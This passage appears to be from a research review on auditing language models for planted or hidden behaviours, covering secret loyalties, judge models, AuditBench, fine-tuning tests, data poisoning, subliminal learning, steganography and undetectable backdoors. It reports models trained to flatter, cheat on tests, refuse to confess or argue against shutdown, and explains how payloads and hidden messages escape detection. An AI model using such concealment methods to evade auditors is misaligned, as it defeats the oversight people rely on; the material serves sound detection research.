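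Even with both facts, the auditors could not trust what they saw without controls. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model writes a scenario, the suspect model acts in it, and other models grade the result. Given both the politician and the condition, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits before any loyalty training. In one control on the 7-billion-parameter model, the five simple techniques produced loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others.

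Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could find the loyalty by testing every combination of a plausible politician and a plausible condition. This takes far more work than searching a list of directions, because a behavioural audit needs new conversations for every combination, whereas auditors can test one set of recorded activations against a million candidates. With 1,000 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, they would have to run a million audits.

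Examining activations would make the search easier if the loyalty left a trace in them during ordinary conversations. The study did not look at activations, but it measured how much the models' outputs had changed. On ordinary conversations, the KL divergence from the original model was below 0.006 per token, so even an ideal detector that sees one token is wrong at least 47 per cent of the time. The evidence adds up over many tokens, so auditors with the original model could eventually prove that something had changed, though not that the change was a loyalty. The activations may have changed more than the outputs, since a model can compute things that don't affect its next word.

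### Looking at the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They gave a language model 100 random conversations from the training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5 per cent of the data was designed to instil the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from that part. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. The model didn't need to be told the politician or the condition, because the training examples showed the harmful behaviour openly.

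These samples are tiny, but an auditor needs only one genuine example to start an investigation. A bigger limitation is that auditors need access to the training data, and the examples have to look suspicious. Models can pick up a preference for an animal from lists of numbers, for instance, and a monitor reading those lists would probably find nothing suspicious.

### Judges that don't know the category

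Even when the evidence is in plain view, detection suffers if the judge doesn't know what kind of influence to look for. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, defined ten categories of hidden intention, including covert advertising, false claims of consensus and emotional manipulation. They then prompted two small models to produce answers that openly displayed one of these intentions, along with an equal number of clean answers. Other language models judged each answer after reading the definition of the relevant category, all ten definitions, or only a general description of manipulation:

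| Judge | Definitions given | Intentions caught | Clean answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The relevant one | 88% | 10% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 91% | 29% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 80% | 19% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | The relevant one | 82% | 11% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 82% | 21% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 73% | 10% | 0.75 |
| o3 | The relevant one | 78% | 10% | 0.81 |
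| o3 | All ten | 67% | 13% | 0.71 |
| o3 | None | 48% | 3% | 0.57 |

Some of the extra false alarms may be correct detections, because an answer can contain an intention other than the one the researchers planted. That can't explain the missed cases. The results probably also overstate how well the judges would detect real manipulation, which would be less blatant and might extend over several turns of conversation.

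The list of ten definitions helped less than the F1 scores suggest. GPT-4.1's F1 rose from 0.77 without the list to 0.83 with it, mostly because the judge flagged more answers of every kind. Its overall accuracy on the balanced test barely changed, from about 80 per cent without the list to 81 per cent with it. If only one answer in 100 contained a hidden intention, about 8 per cent of GPT-4.1's alarms would be correct when it was given the relevant definition, 4 per cent when it was given none and 3 per cent when it was given all ten.

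The list of directions was much more useful because auditors could raise the threshold to compensate for its length. They can't do that with these judges, which answer only yes or no. If an auditor ran GPT-4.1 once for each of the ten categories, and the false alarms were independent, it would flag about 65 per cent of clean answers at least once. A judge that gave a reliable numerical score might avoid this problem.

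A description can also change what behaviour an automated auditor provokes. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. In one pairing of auditor and suspect model, the average cheating score on Petri's ten-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the suspect's behaviour on a related test. The records came with a summary of that test, and the summary alone produced most of the increase across the four pairings. The auditor may have learned from it what kind of situation to construct.

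The effect didn't recur when the researchers set up the cheating scenario differently, and extra material had no consistent effect on two other behaviours. A low score in such an audit may therefore reflect the auditor's knowledge or the test's setup as much as the model's tendencies.

### Auditing games with internal tools

In a 2025 test of blind auditing, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four human teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, using evidence that included features in the model's activations. The result is encouraging for internal inspection, but it involved one model, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

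In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

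With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the activations at all. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the suspect then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the activations helped with some models and hurt with others:

- On models trained on documents about their own behaviour, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.
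- On models trained on example conversations, with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for reasons in the agent's records and found that it sometimes barely used a helpful tool. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the suspect continue plain text without the second model's help, it never did. This tool doesn't use the activations, but the result shows that an agent can ignore good evidence of any kind.

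One tool altered the suspect model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

The agent also failed to turn accurate clues into the right hypothesis. One suspect cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features found one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for that kind of cheating.

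In other cases, a hint was enough for the agent to find the hidden behaviour. One model criticised laws regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight after the same tool revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an Activation Oracle. The activations contained useful evidence, but the agent still had to guess what it meant and ask the right questions.

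No internal tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Several of these tools read the model's activations on 50 general-purpose prompts, which may not have triggered this behavior. The agent using the tools was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might make better use of them.

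### When a copy of the original is available

Auditors who have the original model can find the direction of a shift without guessing the goal. They subtract the original model's activations from the suspect model's on the same texts, which also removes much of the random variation and makes a small shift easier to see than in the earlier calculation.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. Within each group, they adjusted the training so the models showed the quirk about equally often. Their strongest results generally came from comparing the trained models with the original model, which auditors of leading models often don't have in any useful form.

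Even with the original, success depended on how the researchers had trained the quirk. The hardest models to read were often those whose quirk came from data blended into a normal stage of training. In another group, the quirk was as strong as in the main set, but an Activation Oracle led to the right answer 16 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the main set. So the frequency of a behaviour is a poor guide to how visible it is inside the model.

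These results also qualify the earlier finding that mixing in unrelated training data hides traces of fine-tuning. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered an Activation Oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

### Fine-tuning as a test

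*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a behaviour that doesn't require knowing what triggers it. Auditors briefly train the suspect model on overt examples of the behaviour and see how readily it learns them. A model that already behaves this way in some circumstances should need only a small adjustment to do so everywhere, while a model without the behaviour has to learn it from the beginning.

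Ordinary fine-tuning would hide this difference, because almost any model can learn a simple behaviour when all its trainable parameters are free to change. Kane and colleagues therefore update only a random fraction of them, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. With too small a fraction, neither model learns anything. They train for 100 steps in most of the experiments, then have another language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are hard for any model to learn, they calculate

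recovered elicitability = score after limited training / score after full training

A value near 1 means that limited training brought out nearly all of the behaviour. The value means little by itself, so auditors need to compare it with the values for similar models or for other behaviours in the same model.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. Depending on the model, they flattered bad reasoning, left out obvious risks, argued against being shut down, recommended harmful quick fixes, or left tasks unfinished. Five control models always behaved well. Ten established ways of provoking hidden behaviour could not distinguish the two groups. After training on 450 examples that never mentioned the lack of review, with 5 per cent of the parameters free to change, every model with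 a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

The researchers then trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours. Four of them readily picked up their own hidden behaviour but not the others. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished.

The method also worked when the examples did not exactly match the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues tested smaller versions of seven AuditBench models, chosen because their behaviours were clearly present. For the model sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid release of powerful models. All seven learned the related behaviour more readily than the original model. Similarly, a roughly correct direction can be much better than none.

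The results on behaviours that nobody had planted are perhaps the most relevant to real audits. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier research team needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this, and the same search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters free to change, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Another test distinguished a Gemma model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation from two models that do not.

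With limited fine-tuning, auditors therefore don't need to know when a behaviour appears, but they still have to guess roughly what it is. Kane and colleagues don't know how close the guess has to be. They have not measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or flags a model without one, and have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A model might also learn a behaviour quickly because the behaviour resembles something harmless it already does. Even a correct result does not show what triggers the behaviour, so auditors could not tell how often it would occur in use.

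Trying many guesses seems feasible, at least for small models. The main experiments on the first five models and their controls took 993 training runs and about 291 hours on a single processor, or roughly 18 minutes per run. Testing 1,000 candidate behaviours once each on a model of that size would take about as long, and the necessary controls and repeats would multiply that time. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models would be a harder test because they distinguish between politicians. Examples that favour the wrong politician might not bring out the loyalty, and Kane and colleagues did not test a behaviour that specific.

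## How small can a hidden influence be and still change a model?

Kane and colleagues' test looks for a hidden behaviour in the finished model. Auditors who have the training data can also search the data, as in the secret-loyalty study, where a language model rated training conversations. The training set is then the cover, and the documents an attacker altered to plant the behaviour are the payload. The attacker has to alter enough documents to change the model but few enough to escape notice. The square-root law suggests how many might escape notice, but only experiments can show how many are needed to change a model.

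### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with a simple backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

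The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 altered examples to make this work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. One likely reason is that ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

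### A fixed payload in a growing cover

If the payload stays at 250 documents while the training set grows, the ratio of payload to √n falls from 0.25 for a million documents to 0.008 for a billion. The payload therefore becomes harder to detect with statistics computed over the whole training set. In the experiments, the largest model had about 22 times as much training text as the smallest, so the ratio was about 4.7 times lower, yet the backdoor worked just as well.

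Suppose an auditor scores every document for some property, such as how predictable its words are. Assume that the scores of clean documents are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor can add up all the scores or look for individual documents with extreme ones:

| Documents in training set | 250/√n | Shift per altered document that moves the total by 3 standard deviations | Score that about one clean document exceeds by chance |
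|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.25 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.008 | 380 | 6.0 |

No realistic document is 380 standard deviations from the average, so the total is useless for the larger training set. But a single document stands out once its score is well above 6, and this threshold hardly rises as the training set grows. The square-root law describes payloads whose individual alterations are too faint to recognise. It offers little protection to a few conspicuous documents like the ones in this experiment, which contained long stretches of gibberish.

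A developer can also discard suspicious documents without being sure about any of them. A filter that wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of a billion documents loses a million, which the developer can spare. If it also removes 60 per cent of the 250 altered documents, 100 remain, which was too few in the experiments. An attacker could respond by planting more documents or making them look more ordinary. Random inspection would almost always fail, because a sample of 100 documents from a billion would include one of the 250 only about once in 40,000 attempts.

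A simple backdoor is also much narrower than a broad goal, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their backdoors were not very durable either. After further training on about 100 examples of answering German questions in English, the GPT-3.5 backdoor worked less than 30 per cent of the time. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about it could not choose them so well.

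### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, no single training example shows the behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

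The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time when a rank-1 adapter restricted the change in each block of weights to a single direction. The payload was the same, so a developer who tested the data with unrestricted training might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

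In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect depends on such adapters and appears only when they are neither too restrictive nor too loose. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate for each adapter, the effect was strongest with the most restrictive adapter and declined steadily as the restriction loosened. Using more distinct sequences also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not have the same benefit.

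Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on the system prompt. When the prompt matched the one used in training, one student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. It did so 19.9 per cent of the time with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The training prompt therefore acts as a trigger that nobody designed, and an audit under the wrong prompt would miss most of the effect.

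The measured influence also depends on the question asked. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

### Why the models usually need the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that training on a teacher's outputs can't move a student away from the teacher if both began with the same weights and the changes are small. The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.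 Its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left its output on that input unchanged. The input can be anything, including random numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

The theorem gives the direction of the step, but not how far the student will move. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, measured this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had some extra outputs that its training never used. The student learned only to copy these outputs on images of random noise, and its training included no digits. In one case its first step was about 87 degrees from the teacher's direction, almost a right angle. It still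 learned to recognise digits with 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

A bias can sometimes pass between language models that don't share a starting point. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number lists, and its bias can reach unrelated models. However, Feng and colleagues report that human readers and language models can often find traces of the bias in that data.

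### Effective data cannot be perfectly hidden

A payload that reliably changes a model can't be undetectable to every possible test of the data, because training a model on the data is itself such a test. Like a probe, training can't separate two distributions better than their statistical differences allow. If students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers reliably prefer cats, and students trained on ordinary numbers don't, the two sets of numbers must differ statistically. An auditor could tell them apart by training a student on each set and asking both students about animals. Similarly, anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can test a training set for the backdoor by training a model on it and entering the trigger.

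Finding such a test without knowing the trait is harder, because the evidence in each example may be tiny. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how much data it takes to learn the teacher's trait. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. The student had to work out this vector from the teacher's number sequences. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly when the student was given the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. It did much worse when given only the tokens the teacher had sampled, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

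The trait was therefore identifiable from little data, but random choices of tokens obscured it. The Fisher information, which sets the constant in the square-root law, determines how quickly the evidence accumulates here too. Let λ be the Fisher information per token along some direction, and δ the size of the teacher's shift in that direction. The average training signal is λδ and its random error over N tokens is about √(λ/N), so

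signal / noise = λδ / √(λ/N) = δ√(λN)

Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of tokens needed, both for the student to learn the trait and for an auditor who has only the data to detect it. Larger data sets make a faint trait easier to learn, but also easier to detect if the auditor knows what to measure. With the backdoor, by contrast, the payload stays at 250 documents, and more clean data only dilutes the evidence.

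### Where the signal sits in the student

An auditor can also look for the trait in the student's activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal, and the average change in the student's activations after training. The two changes pointed in similar directions. Resetting the student's activations to their original values along the direction of the student's change removed more than half of the trait. Adding the teacher's direction to an untrained model also largely predicted which animal preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither training the student nor adding the teacher's direction produced the preference.

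An influence can leave a trace in a model's activations without changing its behaviour. In the same study, students also learned random directions that carried no recognisable trait.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) put the teacher's bias directly into its activations, again as a steering vector. The student's activations then shifted in a similar direction, mostly in the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher. This method could transmit whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". The students gave these statements a higher probability than before, but the probability remained low.

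Morgulis and Hewitt still recovered the bias from the number sequences. They froze the original model and trained a single vector to make those sequences more likely. This vector was close to the teacher's. When they added it to the model's activations, another language model could often describe the bias from the steered model's answers. Here, auditing the data revealed a statement that the students would rarely have made. But the method assumes that the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, and it failed in preliminary tests on teachers that had been given only an instruction.

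The signal does not seem to depend on a few particular activations. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students copied only some randomly chosen numbers from the teacher's internal state. Those that copied 500 or more acquired nearly the teacher's full preference, and the transfer largely disappeared only when students copied a single number.

### Auditing the data

A large collection of number lists may look suspicious even when each list looks innocent. Amram's base model could detect some animal preferences by combining its scores for 30 lists. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, analyzed whole sets of written answers after filters had removed explicit mentions of the bias. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, averaged these across the set, and subtracted the average for clean answers to the same questions.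 They then listed the 20 topics closest to the difference.

When the clean answers came from the same model as the biased ones, a topic related to the bias appeared in 97 per cent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. When the auditor didn't know which model had written the data and compared it with clean answers from other models, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. Much of the problem is again the lack of a reference distribution, because each model has its own style.

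Every answer in these data sets came from a biased teacher. If only 1 per cent of them had, the average shift would be 100 times smaller. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so an auditor would need about 10,000 times as many answers to get the same separation.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a different audit, SALVE, which searches for a prompt that would explain the data. Given preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. The researchers also ran it on randomly chosen data as a control.

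### Auditing the student

Madl argues that the right audit depends on which part of the model carries the trait. In the digit networks, the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's direction predicted before training whether the trait would transfer, with an AUROC of 0.997. Computing this measure requires access to the teacher's weights, and it did not predict transfer reliably in language models, where its AUROC was 0.94 on one model and 0.49 on another. A low measure could also be falsely reassuring, because some traits still passed fully between separately trained models.

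Each of those traits was a preference for a single word. A teacher that favours "seven" also makes words such as "six" and "eight" more likely. When the student learned these related probabilities, its probability of saying "seven" rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5, although Madl had left that word out of its training.

The trait was hard to predict before training but easy to find afterwards. Madl compared the finished student's word probabilities with those of clean students and looked for the word whose probability had risen most unusually. This method, which doesn't require knowing the word in advance, distinguished students with a trait from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.996 in two model families.

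That rule did not apply to conditional behaviour. Madl trained a student on the outputs of a sycophantic teacher, one that agrees with users even when they are wrong, but left out words that directly express agreement or correction. The student acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's sycophancy. The training prompts still contained factual claims, so the data were more related to the trait than random numbers are.

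Madl reports that four audits missed this behaviour. The word scan did flag the student as unusual, but no single word showed what was wrong, and correcting the most suspicious words did not remove the behaviour. An auditor who suspected sycophancy could find it with Madl's own measure, which compares how often the student agrees with false claims and with true ones.

A secret trigger makes such a direct test much harder. Madl also passed on to the student a harmless stand-in for a dangerous backdoor, a trigger that made it accept requests it would otherwise refuse. The word scan again found only a side effect. A search for inputs that produce the behaviour without the trigger failed in both model families tested. Madl did not try probes on activations, a search for the trigger itself, or fine-tuning as a test, so a method like that of Kane and colleagues might still detect the backdoor.

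## Can anything be hidden from every possible detector?

An untried test might have found Madl's backdoor, but some mathematical results apply to every possible test. A hider who reproduces the cover's distribution exactly leaves no evidence. A hider can also leave evidence that no feasible computation would find.

### Matching the cover exactly

With perfect security, Alice's safe payload can grow in proportion to the size of the cover rather than its square root. She doesn't need to know the distribution of innocent covers, as long as she can produce as many of them as she likes. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, analyses a method called rejection sampling. Alice and Bob share a key that assigns a random-looking string of b bits to every possible letter. Alice composes innocent letters until the key assigns one of them the bits she wants to send, then posts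 that letter. The assignment doesn't depend on what the letters say, so the ones she posts look like any others. Willie could detect the message only by distinguishing the key's assignment from a truly random one, which good cryptographic functions make infeasible.

A letter has the right b bits with a probability of 1 in 2^b, so Alice has to compose about 2^b letters to find one she can send. Ten bits take about 1,000 attempts, and 100 bits in one letter would take about 10^30. Splitting those 100 bits across ten letters would take about 10,000 attempts. Her total payload then grows in proportion to the number of letters she sends, but at a very low rate.

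Dedić, Itkis and colleagues proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (2008) that no secure and reliable method can do much better if the sender can only draw samples. To hide more, she has to know something about the distribution. The samples must also be independent, and Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer may not be able to produce independent samples. Few people could write 1,000 unrelated replies to the same letter, and a warden could exploit any pattern among them.

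In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin calculated how much a sender can hide if she does know the distribution. They assumed that the elements of the cover are independent and all follow the same distribution. Every ordering of the same elements is then equally likely, so the warden can learn something only from how often each value occurs. A code that preserves those counts becomes perfectly secure once Alice and Bob scramble the positions with a secret key. The payload can be a fixed share of the cover, and requiring perfect security does not reduce capacity when the cover is a series of fair coin tosses.

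In practice, Alice would have to estimate the distribution. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) report in *Hiding Information in Noise* that an estimate can be enough to escape the square-root law, because a larger cover also gives Alice more material to learn from.

The earlier formula for binary pixels shows how this works. Suppose Alice measures the share of ones in N innocent pixels, then replaces all n pixels of her picture with encrypted data adjusted to that share. The average squared error of her estimate is p(1 − p)/N. Putting this in place of (q − p)², with m = n, gives

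total D ≈ n / (2N)

If she has studied 25 times as many pixels as she sends, D is 0.02, the same as for a single toss of the loaded coin, however large the picture is. But describing photographs takes far more than one number. With k numbers to estimate, D is about k times as large, so to keep D at 0.02, a model with a million numbers would require 25 million innocent pixels for every pixel sent. This helps explain why better detectors kept catching hiders who tried to imitate photographs.

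A sender can also hide more when the warden's reference is unreliable. In covert radio, *Reliable Deniable Communication* proves that the safe payload can grow in proportion to n when nobody knows the exact noise level in advance. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, the square-root limit returns if the warden can measure the noise during quiet periods, unless a jammer keeps changing the noise at random. Differences among innocent models cause a similar problem for auditors.

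### Why language models changed the debate

Ker asked in 2010 whether it was realistic to know a cover's exact distribution, and how anyone could tell that a real system was perfect. Nobody has a good answer for photographs. But if a sender's innocent messages would come from a language model, the sender has their exact distribution.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that an encoding method is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling, a way of pairing encrypted messages with texts so that each keeps its normal distribution. For example, suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the sender's encrypted bit is 0, she writes the first token. If it is 1, she writes the second token 60 per cent of the time and the third 40 per cent. Encrypted bits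 are 0 and 1 equally often, so the tokens appear with exactly their usual probabilities, yet Bob can read the bit.

Real probabilities rarely divide this neatly, so one token usually only narrows down the message, and Bob has to combine many tokens. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence from normal output was about the size of computer rounding errors, while three earlier methods diverged by many orders of magnitude more. However, according to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), Bob sometimes decodes the message incorrectly with this method, and the computation is slow for a large vocabulary.

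The payload also can't exceed the unpredictability of the model's output. The speech model's output averaged only 0.35 bits of unpredictability per step, so 10,000 steps could carry at most about 3,500 bits. A model that always writes its most probable token can't carry a payload of this kind.

Perfect security also depends on what the warden considers innocent. If Willie expects Alice to write her own letters, text from GPT-2 may arouse suspicion even if it carries no hidden message. Auditors who run a model themselves can also choose the random numbers that select its tokens. In principle, they could then calculate exactly which text an honest copy would produce and compare it with the model's actual output.

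### Does perfectly hidden text leave traces in the activations?

Perfect security of a text guarantees nothing about the activations of the model that wrote it. The divergence for the text and the activations together has two parts:

D(text and activations) = D(text) + average D(activations, given the text)

Perfect steganography makes the first part zero, but the second can be any size.

Whether a probe of a model's activations can detect a hidden message depends on what encodes the message. If a separate program selects the tokens, the model only calculates probabilities and processes the resulting text. Its activations are the same as they would be for an innocent text with the same words, so a probe would find nothing. If the model encodes the message itself, its activations may reveal it, as they did in Westphal and colleagues' leaking models.

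A model that acts on a hidden goal usually has to change the distribution of its text. The main exception is a goal of passing on secrets, because the model can encode a message in its choice among equally natural texts.

### Evidence that no efficient test can find

Encryption is the most familiar case of evidence that exists but can't feasibly be detected. Suppose a program expands a 128-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key and distinguish the program's output from coin tosses almost perfectly. A real warden can't try every key. If the program is secure, no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing, even though the total variation distance between its output and coin tosses is almost 1.

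Some proofs about language models' simpler relatives, image and loan classifiers, rely on a statistical problem with the same property. Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions in which data vary most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction when it involves only a few of the coordinates. As a detection problem, it gives the warden t points with d coordinates each and asks which of these is true:

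- There is no signal, and the coordinates are independent with a variance of 1.
- There is a hidden direction, involving only k of the coordinates, along which the variance is 1 + θ.

Suppose a dataset has a million points with a million coordinates each, and a hidden direction that depends equally on 100 of those coordinates has excess variance θ = 0.1. Someone who knows the direction can measure the variance along it with an error of only about 0.0014. The excess is about 70 times that error, so they can easily detect it.

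A warden who doesn't know the direction could check the million coordinates one by one, but the 100 that carry the signal wouldn't stand out. Each has a variance of 1.001, which is less than one standard deviation above normal, while chance alone will put some of the million about five standard deviations off. He could also test every possible direction of this kind. The right one would stand out, since the highest score among the wrong ones would be about 47 standard deviations, but there are about 10^472 directions, far too many to test.

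Ignoring constant factors, an exhaustive search works when θ is above √(k ln d / t), which is about 0.04 here. The known efficient methods for very sparse directions need θ above k√(ln d / t), or about 0.4. Between these two levels, the data contain enough evidence to detect the direction, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently. These efficient methods need about k times as many points as an exhaustive search to detect the same θ.

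Nobody has proved that a better efficient method is impossible. The main reason to believe that none exists is a link between sparse PCA and the planted clique problem. In that problem, coin tosses decide which pairs of people in a large group are friends, but somebody may have secretly made k of the people all friends with one another. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened when k is much smaller than the square root of the group's size. An efficient method for sparse PCA in the difficult range would also solve this problem.

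### Backdoors with proofs of undetectability

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagined a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested.

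"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier, but assumes that auditors can only submit inputs and see the answers. Even with the original model for comparison, these auditors can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the backdoored one. The second holds even against auditors who see all the weights and the training data, but covers only certain simple networks that rely on a layer of random weights.

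Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second kind of result to image classifiers of types in actual use. The table summarises the guarantees:

| Paper | What auditors can see | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Answers only | Any classifier | Forging digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Two types of simple random network | Lattice problems for one type, sparse PCA for the other |
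| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA |

If auditors have the weights, these proofs also rule out any efficient probe that would reveal the backdoor on inputs the auditors could generate. Activations are computed from the weights and the input, so such a probe would itself be an efficient detector. The proofs don't rule out noticing something when the attacker uses the trigger, because the model then does something the auditors could not make it do.

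The guarantee for image classifiers also depends on the reference distribution. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some of its weights, rather than with the original itself. They assume that the original makes its decisions by a wide enough margin that the noise doesn't change them. An auditor with the original weights could therefore tell that someone had altered the model, but not whether the change was only noise. In practice, unexplained noise in a model's weights might be reason enough to reject the model.

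In tests of the backdoor on nine combinations of model type and image collection, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where guessing scores 0. However, the backdoored models were 1.5 to about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals on ordinary images. Auditors who knew the original's accuracy could notice an 8-point drop, unless harmless noise lowered accuracy by as much.

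### Do the proofs cover goals acquired in training?

All these proofs require someone who deliberately designs the backdoor and can tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. A goal that emerges during ordinary training has no such designer, and we wouldn't expect the training process to hide it behind a problem that is hard to solve.

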